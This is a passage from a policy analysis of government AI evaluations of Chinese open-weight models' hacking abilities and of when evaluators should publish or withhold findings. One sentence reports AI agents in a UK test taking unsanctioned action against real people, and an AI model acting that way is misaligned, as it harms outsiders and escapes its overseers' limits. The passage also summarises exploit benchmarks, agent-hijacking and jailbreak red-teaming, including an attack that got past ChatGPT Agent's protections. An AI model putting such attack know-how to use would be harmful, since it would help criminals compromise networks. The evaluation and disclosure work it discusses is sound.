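In September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, a ranking that excludes closed American models. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 61 percent, slightly above the 57.2 percent CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July. But GLM-5.3's score is the best of three attempts, while Mythos Preview's appears to be an average. The Japanese institute's single-attempt score of 52.1 percent for GLM-5.3 is probably a fairer comparison with Mythos Preview, even though the tests used different software.

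By either score, GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in about two and a half months. The Japanese tests also show a change in the kind of attack it could build. GLM-5.3 reached the third of five levels or higher on 31 flaws, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and five for GLM-5.2. It reached the top level on eight, seven with code execution and one with control over the next instruction. The institute confirmed these results by running the code the model submitted, so a description of an attack alone earned no credit.

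GLM-5.3 succeeded in 7 of 41 tasks, well short of the 20 that the strongest models had averaged in the joint assessment. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 32 percent. More attempts or better settings might raise the rate, but on this evidence "comparable to Mythos Preview" describes GLM-5.3's average score better than its performance on the final and most damaging stage.

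Fasano and colleagues made the comparison at Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and they contrast GLM-5.3's weak safeguards with those of Anthropic's models. However, they know Mythos Preview well, and they acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too. CAISI, the Japanese institute and Irregular, which don't share Anthropic's commercial interest, all found GLM-5.3 to be strong.

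Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three of them at least once. It moved from one compromised application to internal services, opened new connections between machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. This was the best performance Irregular had recorded from an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

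A later Epoch AI test came closer to a real attack than ExploitBench does, because it targeted Firefox flaws that users could not yet have patched. Mozilla sometimes publishes a security fix in Firefox's code before users receive the update, and anyone can read the fix and work out the flaw. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

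### Behind the frontier and still able to attack

UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier but could attack weakly defended company networks. The first finding compares Kimi K3 with other models, so it doesn't reduce the risk described in the second. A small firm with old software and shared passwords is still vulnerable to Kimi K3, even though Mythos Preview could break in faster.

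For most organisations the second finding matters more. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could use a model of GLM-5.2's level to run teams of hacking agents on private computers, with a person checking in now and then. He describes a criminal economy that already includes access brokers, who sell ways into companies' networks. The Last Ones starts the model with the kind of access these brokers sell, so that starting point is less artificial than it looks.

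The weaker models are also cheaper to use. UK AISI compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. It put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for V4 Pro. A criminal who attacks hundreds of firms can accept a low success rate at such prices, although each failure on a real network risks discovery.

GLM-5.3, the newer model, needs less hardware to run than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released it under the permissive MIT licence and gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's. Stored at 8 bits per weight, the model takes up about 320 gigabytes. Attackers don't necessarily pay for the hardware. The Japanese institute cites a report of intruders running an open-weight model inside a cloud account they had hijacked.

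The House committees describe break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, the model was good enough to help against targets that should have been better protected than the network in The Last Ones, even though DeepSeek models had trailed in these tests. The reports don't establish how much of the work the model did, and a skilled attacker might have succeeded without it.

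The lag matters more to organisations with strong defences, because they can use the head start. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Each still needs a fix, and each fix has to reach users. After the Firefox result, browser makers have good reason to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, whether the next open-weight model is four months behind or seven.

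## Deciding which findings to publish and which to withhold

Browser makers can prepare for a model like GLM-5.3 only if someone tells them what it can do. Attackers can read the same warning, so evaluators also have to decide how much detail to leave out.

### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One form is the data hazard, which comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person may be able to work out the details. Showing that something is possible can also encourage others to try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods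 to choose from, and a warning about the most effective ones shortens the search.

In an AI evaluation, a working attack that the model wrote is a data hazard, while the statement that GLM-5.2 is the best free model for hacking is an attention hazard. Evaluators of open-weight models mostly have to worry about attention hazards, since the weights are already public. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that discussing public information can do no further harm.

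Testing can also create new hazardous information. CAISI's automated search for hijacking attacks produces new attacks suited to each model, and these would presumably work on some real products that use the model. Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for information that makes an opponent stronger. His example is military research that leaks, allowing an opponent to use a country's own inventions against it.

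Secrecy carries risks too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may conclude that it must be valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, if CAISI usually published cyber scores but withheld the score of one strong model, readers would probably guess that it was alarming.

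Bostrom lists these harms but doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. An evaluator can use his categories to identify what could go wrong with a report, but they aren't enough to decide whether to publish it.

### Written rules and habits

The clearest written policy is in UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

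UK AISI says in *Our Research Agenda* that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. It describes its cyber work at some length, including more than 80 automated tests, but leaves out its work on dual-use science (scientific skills that are useful but open to misuse). That category appears to include chemistry and biology, so the institute discloses less about them than about hacking.

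UK AISI also limits what its own staff can see. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes restricting information to need-to-know groups and using code names for each main AI company and each pre-release test. These measures protect commercial secrets and information about how to remove a model's safeguards.

Other official statements leave even more to judgement, and an official could cite any of them to justify either publishing or withholding almost any result. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promises to share results with other countries where this can be done "safely, securely and appropriately". Members of the international network of AI safety institutes agreed at their first meeting to share results and tools with one another "as appropriate", a phrase the White House later used in the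 AI Action Plan.

CAISI does not explain in its GLM-5.2 report how it decided what to publish, so readers have to infer its practice from what it has released. It labels its tests for hijacking, malicious hacking requests and sensitive biology questions as private, and its program-rewriting test, PortBench, as non-public, but does not say why.

UK AISI began naming the models in its published results while Britain's written policy stayed in place. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute's first published results covered five models under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow. By spring 2026 the institute was publishing cyber results for named models, as in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A policy of publishing a selection allows both practices.

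Developers also keep some information from the public. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI lists these materials but does not reproduce them. It acknowledges that they helped the institute find weaknesses that would have been much harder for outsiders to find.

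### A ladder of disclosure

An evaluator can reveal anything from very little about a test to nearly everything. The options below are ordered from least to most detailed, and revealing more detail is usually more dangerous.

1. **That a test took place.** In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It gave no results.
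2. **A summary judgement.** CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" harder to hijack than other open-weight models.
3. **A score.** GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the marks on ExploitBench.
4. **The method.** CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per ExploitBench task and described the agent software it used.
5. **The test items.** Anyone can obtain the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive, but not CAISI's 30 malicious requests.
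6. **Transcripts and working attacks.** These would include the exploit code a model wrote, or the exact text that hijacked it.

The table shows the most detailed level at which outsiders can examine each report's tests. "Test items" means at least some of the tasks are public, usually because CAISI used an existing public benchmark.

| Report | Cyber ability | Hijacking and misuse | Political bias |
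|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Test items | Method, with some public test items | Method |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Score, with methods in the DeepSeek report | – | Score, with methods in the DeepSeek report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Test items | – | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Test items | Method for hijacking and hacking requests, less for biology | – |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Test items for ExploitBench, method for The Last Ones | Summary judgement | – |
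| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Test items | – | – |

Neither CAISI's GLM-5.2 report nor the joint assessment of Kimi K3 includes transcripts or working attacks. This follows the usual practice. Withholding does the most good here because a criminal could copy a finished exploit and use it on an unpatched computer without having a model.

The hacking tasks in ExploitBench use real and serious flaws in Chrome, but the tasks are public because Chrome's developers have already fixed those flaws. CAISI keeps the 30 malicious requests private. A list of questions about sabotage and attack code would teach a criminal little, so the secrecy mainly protects the test. A developer that had the list could train its next model to refuse exactly those requests. Publishing the biology questions, by contrast, could create an idea hazard even without any answers, because a well-chosen question can itself direct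 someone to a dangerous technique.

Publishing less detail also makes a result harder to check. Japan's AI Safety Institute used the wrong settings when it first scored GLM-5.3, and a reader shown only the score could not have spotted the mistake. One compromise is to let outsiders run models on secret tests without seeing the questions. NIST is starting a programme that might make this possible by giving researchers a sequestered environment for evaluations.

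### What the GLM-5.2 biology test leaves out

CAISI notes in its GLM-5.2 report that its biology test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so the report does not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The lack of an accuracy score for the biology answers doesn't show that CAISI measured accuracy and withheld the result. The test is in the report's section on safeguards, which examines whether a model refuses requests. CAISI scored the malicious hacking requests in much the same way, by compliance and relevant keywords. To check the accuracy of the biology answers, it would have needed experts and an answer key. That key would have been more dangerous than anything in the report, so CAISI may have decided not to create it.

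Some evidence also suggests that a more sensitive result exists. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, so CAISI had some way to measure them. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow for testing in classified settings. And the GLM-5.2 report covers both ability and safeguards for hacking, but only safeguards for biology. This evidence is also consistent with CAISI not having run a biology capability test, because it may have lacked the time in the three weeks between the model's release and the end of the assessment.

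There is firmer evidence that CAISI withheld details of the biology test it did run. It reports how many hacking requests it used and which activities they covered, but not how many biology questions it asked or what they were about. CAISI must have this information, and more likely left it out from caution than for lack of space.

If CAISI has an accuracy score, withholding it hides only part of the evidence about GLM-5.2's knowledge of biology. CAISI published the model's scores on GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience, two tests of ordinary science that include biology. Private groups disclose more. The think-tank report that Huxiu published in translation gives DeepSeek-R1 a score of 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 percent to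 60 percent in two years. It did not name the models, so officials and the public were warned about the trend without anyone learning which model to download.

### The case for publishing

Withholding a model's score does little good if a criminal can cheaply run the same test. GLM-5.2 had been on Hugging Face for a month when CAISI published its report, so anyone could download it and run ExploitBench to see whether it could write exploits. In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.70 per ExploitBench task. At that rate, one run through all 41 tasks would cost about $150.

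This argument is strongest for public benchmarks and weaker for tests that took experts to build, such as The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The British government wrote in 2023 that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. If that is right, a government can sometimes learn things about a public model that almost nobody else could. Running a model well also takes skill. The Japanese institute underrated GLM-5.3 at first because of mistakes in how it ran the model, and an attacker who made the same mistakes would have given up on a very useful model.

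A second reason to publish is that nobody can recall the weights, so a private warning to Z.ai would not make the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded any less dangerous. The people who run networks can still act. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, repeats UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before open models reach the level of today's best closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has a commercial interest in closed models, but the warning comes from UK AISI.

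Officials could warn defenders privately instead. UK AISI already shares findings with other parts of the British government, the US government and national-security partners. Private warnings might work for banks and power companies, which have security teams and contacts in government. They would not reach small firms with old software, the targets that Kimi K3 and similar models are most able to attack.

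Users also have few other sources of safety information. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those models had results by launch. Results for the other 22 came later, when people could already have downloaded any open weights. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models.

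The count gives an obscure model from 2021 the same weight as GLM-5.3, and companies may have run tests that they did not publish. The article also gives no comparable figure for American companies. But important models lack published results too. CAISI notes in its GLM-5.2 report that Z.ai had published no results for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards.

Companies that host Chinese models don't fill this gap either. In Just Security, Daniel Remler writes that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, and that it leaves safety testing to the customer. A small business that rents such a model may have only the developer's claims and a government report to rely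 on.

Remler also argues that if the United States restricts Chinese models without publishing evidence, businesses and allied governments will see the restrictions as arbitrary. This is an equally good reason to publish findings that support a restriction and findings that don't, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks, because allies will soon stop trusting an evaluator that releases only unfavorable findings about a rival's models.

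### The case against

CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, and that the model never refused to develop an exploit. Publishing both findings in one document created a clear attention hazard, because a criminal looking for a free model wants to know how well it hacks and whether it will refuse. The hazard was greater because CAISI is a credible source with no reason to flatter Z.ai.

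Supporters of publication can reply that developers advertise their models anyway. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws, so attackers could learn little new from CAISI's September report. This reply is less convincing for GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had not published any hacking scores. But such rankings soon go out of date. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, one day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did better on the same tests and whose weights were due within ten days.

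It is hard to tell how much attackers rely on rankings. The intruder who broke into South Korean banks reportedly used a DeepSeek model when stronger free models were available. Perhaps the intruder didn't know about them, in which case a published ranking could have helped the intruder choose a better one. Or the hacking tool may have been built around a cheap model that was good enough. The attention hazard is probably real but small, and easier to accept for a model that attackers are already discussing.

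Another objection is that a report reveals what the evaluator can measure. If a developer knows that CAISI's private hacking requests all state a malicious or unauthorised purpose, it could train a model to refuse such requests and help with everything else. The model would then look safe on the test without being much safer. GLM-5.2's results fit this pattern, although Z.ai could have had ordinary reasons for training it that way, since many exploit tasks are legitimate security work.

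Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An evaluator can also change the questions regularly and add tests with a different design, as CAISI did when it paired the malicious requests with exploit tasks that state no purpose. Publishing no method at all would make the test harder to game, but readers couldn't judge whether it was fair, which is a serious drawback when a government is testing a rival's products.

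The rival can also learn from published findings where its models are weak. Bostrom calls information that strengthens a competitor a "competitiveness hazard," and CAISI in effect gives Chinese developers free quality control. DeepSeek could learn from the May 2026 report that V4 Pro was poor at rewriting programs, and fixing that would help China compete. Z.ai could learn that GLM-5.2 answers too many sensitive biology questions, but better biology safeguards would help everyone, including Americans. This objection therefore applies much more to findings about ability than to findings about safety.

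Critics could also argue that publication rewards developers for keeping their weights private. If CAISI reports only on models that anyone can download, a Chinese company can avoid an embarrassing report by offering its best model only through its own service. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that this would not fully protect the company, because the two institutes tested the model before its weights were released. But they could run only some of their tests, so keeping the weights private would still give the company some protection.

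Fewer open-weight releases might not be a bad result. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to improve its safety controls, and officials who worry about hacking should welcome such delays. Fewer releases would hurt users who want a private copy and evaluators who want to test without the developer watching. But a few critical reports probably won't change the developers' plans. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that releasing open weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.

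### Findings about American models

If evaluators published dangerous-capability findings only about foreign models, their argument that publishing warns defenders would look like an excuse, because an attacker who misuses an American model does just as much damage.

UK AISI passes this test fairly easily. Besides its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it published cyber results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from end to end. Remler complains of the opposite imbalance, writing that UK AISI published only on American systems until 2026 and that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it covered in a standalone assessment. UK AISI has also published unflattering news about itself, disclosing that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had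 taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Anthropic and OpenAI are American, though, so the British record doesn't quite test how a state treats its own companies. Britain may find it easier to be open about both sides because none of the models in these reports is British.

CAISI publishes scores for American models in its reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench and CTF-Archive results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all of which scored higher than GLM-5.2. CAISI measured these scores with the developers' filters off, so they show how dangerous the American models would be without that protection, which is highly sensitive information. CAISI reports cyber ability in almost equal detail for both countries' models.

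The treatment is less equal in other ways. These reports use American models as comparisons, and their headline findings are about the Chinese model. In the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI name Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but refer to the strongest competitors only as the most cyber-capable American models. CAISI has also announced that it has done more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, but the announcement contains no findings. Some secrecy is reasonable before a model is released, because its developer can still change it, but that reason is weaker once the model is on sale.

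The difference is clearest for security flaws. On 25 September 2025, CAISI (2025) announced that it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security problems in their systems. It did not describe the problems and instead referred readers to blog posts the companies had published about two weeks earlier, after fixing the flaws. Five days later, NIST itself announced the DeepSeek results, including how often hijacking and jailbreaking attempts succeeded against the models.

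The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI. The American cases involved specific security flaws in particular products, while the DeepSeek report gave success rates for groups of attacks, alongside the American models' rates. An attacker can't learn how to break into anything from a success rate.

### Telling the developer first

CAISI's work with OpenAI shows how notifying a developer before publication can let it fix vulnerabilities first. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported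 the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. In September, OpenAI described the attacks publicly without enough detail for others to repeat them.

UK AISI had a longer collaboration with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 the two teams met roughly every week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and filter training. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a jailbreak that worked on many requests, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents such work as a way to inform governments and help companies.

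There is no sign of similar contact with the Chinese developers. NIST's announcement of its DeepSeek results doesn't mention any notice to DeepSeek. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI quotes Z.ai's claims and comments on them, but doesn't say that it showed Z.ai the findings. UK AISI and CAISI don't mention notifying Moonshot. They may have notified it without saying so, and Moonshot may have known about the test anyway if it hosted the model. But an evaluator that gave notice would have good reason to say so, because that would make the report look fairer.

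Giving DeepSeek advance notice would have done very little about the hacking ability of a model that was already public. For hijacking and jailbreaks, a developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded, but it can add filters to its own service and train the next version to resist these attacks better. Since DeepSeek's hosted service and downloadable weights share the same underlying weaknesses, a few weeks' notice could have helped protect some of its millions of users, with almost no harm to anyone else.

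Security officials have reason to be careful about how much they share. The House committees devoted an annex of their November report to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's cyber force. CAISI can't reasonably be expected to send such a company new hijacking attacks that also work on American models, but it could send a summary and the attacks that are already public. UK AISI has written that it was still working out how to disclose findings that might affect national security, even to friendly companies. In September 2025, it published work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how well the usual rules for reporting software flaws suit AI safeguards.

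Advance notice to the developer mattered most for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July. Before the release, Moonshot could still have added safeguards or postponed it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 a month later. But if Moonshot first learned the results from the public report, it had at most four days to act. A private message a few days earlier would have given it more time without harming defenders, because attackers could not yet download the model.

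### If a Chinese institute did the same

Suppose a Chinese government laboratory downloaded gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and published the model's score on ExploitBench. American officials might dispute the result or the laboratory's motives, but they could not easily call the publication irresponsible, because CAISI has published the same kind of score for GLM-5.2 and UK AISI has published results for OpenAI's closed models.

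They would probably be angrier if the laboratory reported, without first telling OpenAI, that ChatGPT was easy to hijack. OpenAI is used to hearing about such flaws privately and having time to fix them. It would have a reasonable complaint if the report made an attack easier, and a weaker one if the report gave only a success rate for attacks everyone already knew. DeepSeek could make the same complaint about CAISI, with the same limits.

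U.S. officials would not accept the publication of a working attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability. CAISI has not published a comparable attack on a Chinese developer's model in these reports.

Readers would care about the motive even if the rule were the same. The Chinese editor's introduction to the Huxiu translation describes the American report as a product of confrontational thinking and says that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. CAISI's test results are a different kind of document, since that report came from a think tank and made policy recommendations. But American readers would surely be just as suspicious of a Chinese laboratory's findings if the minister responsible praised them as proof of national superiority. If a clear disclosure rule applied to both countries' models, sceptical readers on either side could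 check whether it was followed.

### Judging the DeepSeek and Kimi K3 reports

Under a fair rule, an evaluator would publish only as much detail as helps users and defenders more than attackers. It would tell the developer before publishing whenever the developer can still fix the problem or delay the model's release. It would also publish the same kind of finding, in similar detail, about its own country's models.

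Cyber scores meet the first condition in both reports. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed the American ones at hacking, which gave criminals little reason to choose them. The Kimi K3 assessment was more sensitive because it showed that the model could attack a weakly defended network on its own, but this is also what small firms most need to know. The assessment includes neither exploit code nor a transcript of the one successful attack. Both reports also contain scores for American models. Prior notice made little difference for DeepSeek, whose weights were already public, but the apparent lack of notice for Kimi K3 is a real fault.

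**Findings about refusals** need more care, because criminals can use them to choose a model that will help them. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of malicious requests under a jailbreak that CAISI described as common. Publishing that rate revealed little to people who already used such techniques, and it was very useful to companies considering building a product on the model. CAISI was right to publish it but should have told DeepSeek first, since the company could have improved the filters on its own service. On Kimi K3, the two institutes published too little. They wrote that its safeguards did not prevent hacking attempts, but they gave no count of refusals and did not say whether the hosted version had filters. Those facts would have helped buyers without helping attackers much.

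**Hijacking rates** should be public because the victims are users, who can choose another model or restrict what an agent is allowed to do. The DeepSeek report let them compare Chinese and American models on the same attacks. The text of new attacks should stay private for much longer, perhaps indefinitely, because there is no date by which every vulnerable copy of an open-weight model will be replaced.

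Publishing political-bias scores creates almost no danger, and the only good reason to hide the questions is to stop developers from training on them. When CAISI replaces its questions, it could publish the old ones and their scoring rules, so that readers could see which statements it had counted as propaganda and judge for themselves. It could do the same for American models, whose scores it has already published alongside DeepSeek's.

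The case for withholding is strongest for results on biological ability, which neither the DeepSeek announcement nor the Kimi K3 assessment reports. A refusal rate, such as the one in the GLM-5.2 report, is useful to companies that host a model and reveals little. An accuracy score could direct a dangerous person to the most capable free model, and most users don't need it. CAISI could still say whether it had tested biological ability and shared the result with the officials who need it. To avoid hinting at the result, it would have to make the same statement about every leading model, including American ones.

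## Who decides on publication, and how fast

A disclosure rule works only if the people who run the tests are free to follow it, and CAISI's staff are not. Officials above them have reportedly held up results twice. A former official, speaking under his own name, described how this happened with DeepSeek R1 in 2025, and a newspaper citing unnamed sources reported that it happened with AI models in general in June 2026.

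### The delay over DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Daniel Remler, then at the State Department, writes in Just Security that he saw the institute test R1 within a week of its release. He says the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. NIST published its first DeepSeek results on 30 September, more than eight months after R1's release.

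Remler saw the testing himself, but he wants the government to publish more and offers no documents to support his account of the delay. The dates fit his account reasonably well. A new administration was still filling its posts in early 2025, and the AI Action Plan, which included the instruction to publish, came out only ten weeks before the report. Ordinary work may also explain part of the delay, because the report covered two models that didn't exist in January. But by September buyers had little interest in the original R1, because DeepSeek had released an improved version in May.

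CAISI was much faster with later models:

| Model | Released | CAISI published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (weights due by 27 July) | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
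| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 (weights) | 17 September 2026 | 20 |

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives three agencies 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence.

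It is less clear who decides whether anyone outside the government sees the results. The order directs the agencies to develop the process and determine the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, took this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. But the only thing the agencies "determine" in the previous sentence is the threshold, so the more natural reading is that the director decides which models count as covered. On that reading, the order doesn't assign the decision about sharing to anyone. The difference may not matter much in practice, because someone with authority over classified material would have to clear the results anyway.

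On either reading, the order provides for sharing with developers and researchers and doesn't mention the public. It also doesn't mention CAISI or forbid CAISI to publish its own unclassified tests. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order doesn't distinguish between American and foreign models. The agencies could run the classified tests on a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer, so the government may hold a second, secret set of scores for models on which CAISI has reported publicly.

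A standard clause at the end of the order preserves departments' existing legal authority. That gives CAISI little protection because, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the order does not make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. CAISI already did such work, so a dispute over who was in charge was likely.

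### The reported instruction to stop

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal cited unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

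The Journal's sources also described a disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Caution about dangerous information may therefore not have been the only motive. An agency that wanted to take over CAISI's work would have reason to keep CAISI quiet, although the published accounts don't show that this happened.

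Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the story. She told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Later accounts repeat the claim without adding much evidence. Budd's letter cites the Journal in its first footnote, and the August letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cites the Journal and Transformer, so the two letters do not independently confirm the instruction.

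Their wording also differs. The Journal described a pause tied to the order, whose main testing deadlines fell on 1 August. Budd wrote that officials had reportedly told CAISI to "cease" publication, while Transformer wrote that the administration had "stopped" it. A two-month pause would be fairly mild if the government needed time to agree on what to classify, but an open-ended ban would be a change of policy.

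Budd sent his letter on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish. He argued that open findings help other researchers and testing organisations, and that public comparisons help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Both CAISI publications he cited were about DeepSeek, and he didn't mention any finding about an American model, so officials could have met his specific concern by letting CAISI publish only on Chinese models. Four days later, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), used the word "resume", which implies that publication had already stopped.

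### Two reports in July

CAISI was testing GLM-5.2 when Budd wrote. It finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The cover is dated 8 July, but the report gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17, 2026", so someone was still editing it on the day it came out. CAISI could have spent those nine days on layout, ordinary checking or waiting for permission.

The assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI revised the page on 12 August without saying what they had changed. Britain's involvement may have made this report harder to block, because Cairncross has no authority over a British institute and UK AISI could have published its own results if Washington had refused to join in.

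CAISI published another report in September, on GLM-5.3. It had issued three reports on Chinese models in the eight months before the reported instruction, and it issued three more in the two months from 17 July. If officials did tell CAISI in June to stop publishing everything, the instruction did not last long.

CAISI does not appear to have published a separate assessment of any American model after June. But the GLM-5.2 report included unfiltered hacking scores for three American models, the sort of information that had reportedly worried the White House. Mythos's scores stayed in the report, although an official who wanted to keep its abilities quiet would have had good reason to remove them.

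An exception for Chinese models could explain this record, though no public document states one. It would fit the dates and the Action Plan's instruction to publish on Chinese models, and it would suit an administration that wants American businesses to avoid Chinese products. The lack of reports on American models is weaker evidence for an exception than it looks, because CAISI had released few findings about them before June. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for making test results public.

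Officials may instead have approved each report separately. That would explain the nine-day wait for GLM-5.2 about as well as an exception would. The pause is less likely to have ended because the government finished carrying out the order, since both July reports came out before the 1 August deadline. The Journal's sources may also have described a narrower instruction than its readers understood, for example one covering only tests of unreleased models.

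ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published on 8 November, reports that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". This can't be true of the whole period since June, because the GLM-5.3 report came out in September. Either CAISI stopped publishing again in the autumn, or the phrase refers to research other than the reports on Chinese models. The exception for Chinese models is still the most likely explanation for the summer, but the evidence for it is a pattern of three reports, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department appears to have explained it.

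### Who was in charge

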